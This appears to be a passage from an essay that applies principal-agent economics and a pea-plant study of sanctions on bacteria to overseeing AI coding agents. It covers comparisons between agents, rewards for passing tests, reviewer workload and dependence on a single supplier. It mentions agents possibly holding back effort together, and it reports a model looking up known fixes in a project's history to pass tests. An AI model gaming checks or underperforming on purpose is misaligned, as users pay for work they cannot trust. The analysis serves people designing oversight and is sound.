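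Holmström's article on teams helps explain why anyone would judge workers against one another, fallible as that standard is. It concludes that such comparisons are useful only for the information they provide, and that competition has no value of its own. The information is about luck that the workers share. If five agents that normally pass 90 tasks in 100 all pass 60 this week, the tasks were probably harder, and a principal who compares the agents will rightly penalise none of them. But the comparison would look the same if all five had held back, so they would escape a penalty then too.

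Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share a shortfall. If the model has learned to skip a tedious check, a user who ranks its copies against one another will see only random differences. Using different models helps less than a user might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. The study measured errors, not deliberate failures, so it shows that comparisons between models can miss a shared weakness, but not that models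 hold back together.

The solution is to compare the agents' results with a standard from outside the group. A user could keep a private set of old jobs of known difficulty and mix a few into each week's work. If results have fallen only on the new jobs, those jobs are probably harder, but if they have fallen on the old jobs too, the agents have changed. A plant can't make this comparison because it can't keep a good nodule from last year as a reference. The old jobs stop being useful if an agent can recognise them, and they reveal only a decline from past performance, so a model that had held back from the start would pass.

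### Work that nobody scores

A narrow measure is enough for a plant, since nitrogen is most of what it needs from its bacteria. Employers usually want several things but can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

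Pay affects both how hard people work and what they work on. Suppose a programmer will work 10 hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The employer wants features, which are easy to count, and code that others can maintain, which is hard to judge. If $f$ and $m$ are the hours spent on each, the work is worth:

$$10\sqrt{f} + 10\sqrt{m}$$

The employer then introduces a bonus for features. The programmer puts in 14 hours, all of them on features.

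| Pay | Hours on features | Hours on maintainability | Value of features | Value of maintainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| Bonus for features | 14 | 0 | 37.4 | 0 | 37.4 |

The work is worth less than before, although the employer's only measure of output has risen by two-thirds. The programmer also worked more hours and received a bonus. The programmer would have to spend 20 hours on features just to restore the original value.

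Holmström and Milgrom's general model also includes luck. The principal chooses how strongly pay depends on each measure so as to maximise:

$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\alpha^{T}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

Here $t$ lists the agent's effort on each task, $B$ is what those efforts are worth and $C$ is what they cost the agent. The last term is the cost of making pay uncertain. It grows with the bonus rates $\alpha$, the noise in the measures $\Sigma$ and the agent's dislike of risk $r$. The agent divides its effort in whatever way suits it best under those rates. If a task's measure is noisy, the bonus on that task should be small, as in the single-task model. The new result is that bonuses on the other tasks should also be smaller, even on those the principal can measure perfectly, because the tasks compete for the agent's attention. The best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus.

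This fits some ordinary pay arrangements. Holmström and Milgrom note that a magazine may pay freelance writers by the word but give its staff reporters a salary, and that franchise owners keep what their shops earn while managers of identical company-owned shops may receive no incentive pay. These examples are only suggestive, because freelancers and staff also differ in other ways.

The same can happen with coding agents, because automated tests measure little beyond whether code works. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model since overtaken by newer ones, attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the project developers' own tests on about 38% of the tasks. METR found that none of this working code was ready to add to the project as it stood, because of problems such as missing tests and poor formatting. A user who paid for passed tests would have paid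 in full for unfinished work.

An agent can also satisfy the measure without doing the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to earn a better rating. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when it looked up the correct fixes in the history of the software it was supposed to repair.

A fixed wage would remove the temptation, but it relies on agents that do good work without a bonus, and competition may eliminate them. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) describes an earlier model of science in which laboratories that publish more train more successors. Careless methods spread because they produce more papers, although no scientist in the model changes methods to gain a reward. Braganza's own simulation adds people who care about the real goal,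 and their motivation can hold back this pressure. By analogy, if developers keep whichever version of a model scores best on tests, versions that spend effort on unscored quality will tend to lose, even if the customer pays a flat fee.

The obvious fix is to use broader measures. A user could have a person review a tenth of the code for quality. If carelessness saves the agent 2 per task and a review always detects it, the penalty must be at least 20, ten times what it would be if someone reviewed all the code. This can work as long as the agent has at least 20 to lose. Broader measures also give an agent fewer ways to score well without being useful.

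Holmström and Milgrom propose giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak ones. A user could pay one coding agent for each feature that passes and have another tidy and document the code at a flat rate. This works where the tasks are separable. But much of what makes code maintainable depends on choices made while writing it, so the second agent may have to rewrite it from scratch.

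Dividing work by how measurable it is can also conflict with the remedies for shared output. Corts (2007) argues that making a team jointly accountable exposes each worker to more risk but gives the manager more ways to measure performance, which reduces the neglect of tasks. A customer can judge a finished program on speed, reliability and ease of use, qualities that no single agent's part may have. Testing each part alone makes it clear which agent is at fault but may miss all three qualities. A user who cares about both clear blame and the quality of the whole program will probably need to test the parts and the whole, and attach the harsher penalties to the parts.

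### When the enforcer is under strain

The experiment in *Managing Friends and Foes* mainly tested how a plant's sanctions change when it has another problem. Pea plants spent about four weeks with a fixing and a non-fixing strain. The researchers then put five to seven aphids on some of the plants for three days. Some of the aphids carried a plant virus. Two weeks later, they compared how much space each strain occupied.

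| Comparison | Plants without aphids | Plants that had aphids |
|---|---|---|
| Between nodules with one strain each | Fixing nodules larger | Fixing nodules larger |
| Within nodules that held both strains | Fixing strain filled more space | No detectable difference |

Even a few aphids removed the finer distinction, whether or not they carried the virus. The coarser distinction remained, and it applied to the 85% of nodules that held a single strain. The researchers suggest that the plant's defences against insects interfere with its control over bacteria, or compete with it for resources.

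This result is also relevant to the dispute about mixed nodules because it suggests that the plants without aphids were holding back the non-fixing mutant. If the mutant had filled less space merely because it couldn't take in the plant's carbon, it should have been at the same disadvantage on plants with aphids, but it recovered there.

Timing may still explain part of the contrast in the table. A plant can kill cells inside a nodule quickly, but a whole nodule takes longer to grow or shrink, so two weeks may have been too short for any change between nodules to appear. Among 20 plants exposed to the virus, those with stricter control inside their mixed nodules carried more of it. That would fit a trade-off between defence and sanctions, but the association was weak (p = 0.046) and could run in either direction.

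People who supervise AI agents can run short of attention in a similar way, though this parallel is an inference. If a reviewer can check 100 pieces of code a day and the agents' output rises from 100 to 500, the reviewer can check only one in five. A penalty of 10 for each fault would then have to rise to 50 to have the same effect. If the agents can't lose that much, the penalty stops working when the workload is heaviest. The reviewer would probably give up careful reading of the code first and keep running simple automated tests, much as the coarse distinction persisted in the peas. A user can limit how much work the agents may submit, or choose at random which pieces get a full review so that the agents can't tell which ones will escape it.

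A shortfall can also escape a penalty when the enforcer depends on the partner responsible. The enforcer sees the shortfall and has time to act, but acting would hurt it more than tolerating the shortfall. A pea plant whose nodules mostly hold a poor strain of bacteria is in this position. So is a business with 100 jobs a day and one main AI agent that completes 60% of the jobs it is given. Suppose a better agent completes 80% but can take only 20 jobs a day. If the business uses both, the better agent completes 16 jobs and the main one completes 48, for a total of 64. If it drops the main agent, only 16 jobs get done. The company behind the main agent can work this out too, so it won't take a threat to leave seriously.

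The threat becomes more credible as the better agent's capacity grows. If it could take 80 jobs, the business would get 76 done by using both agents and 64 by dropping the main one, so it would still lose 12 by leaving. It would lose nothing only once the better agent could take all 100. Until then, the business might gain more by building up the alternative than by complaining about the main agent. Spare suppliers let a business replace a partner that shirks, but they cost money while idle. A business might pay a second supplier for a fifth of its work, even when the first is slightly better, so that the second has the capacity and experience to take over.

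The spare supplier must also be a real alternative. If two companies sell agents built on the same underlying model, switching from one to the other would punish the first, but the buyer would get the same faults from the second.
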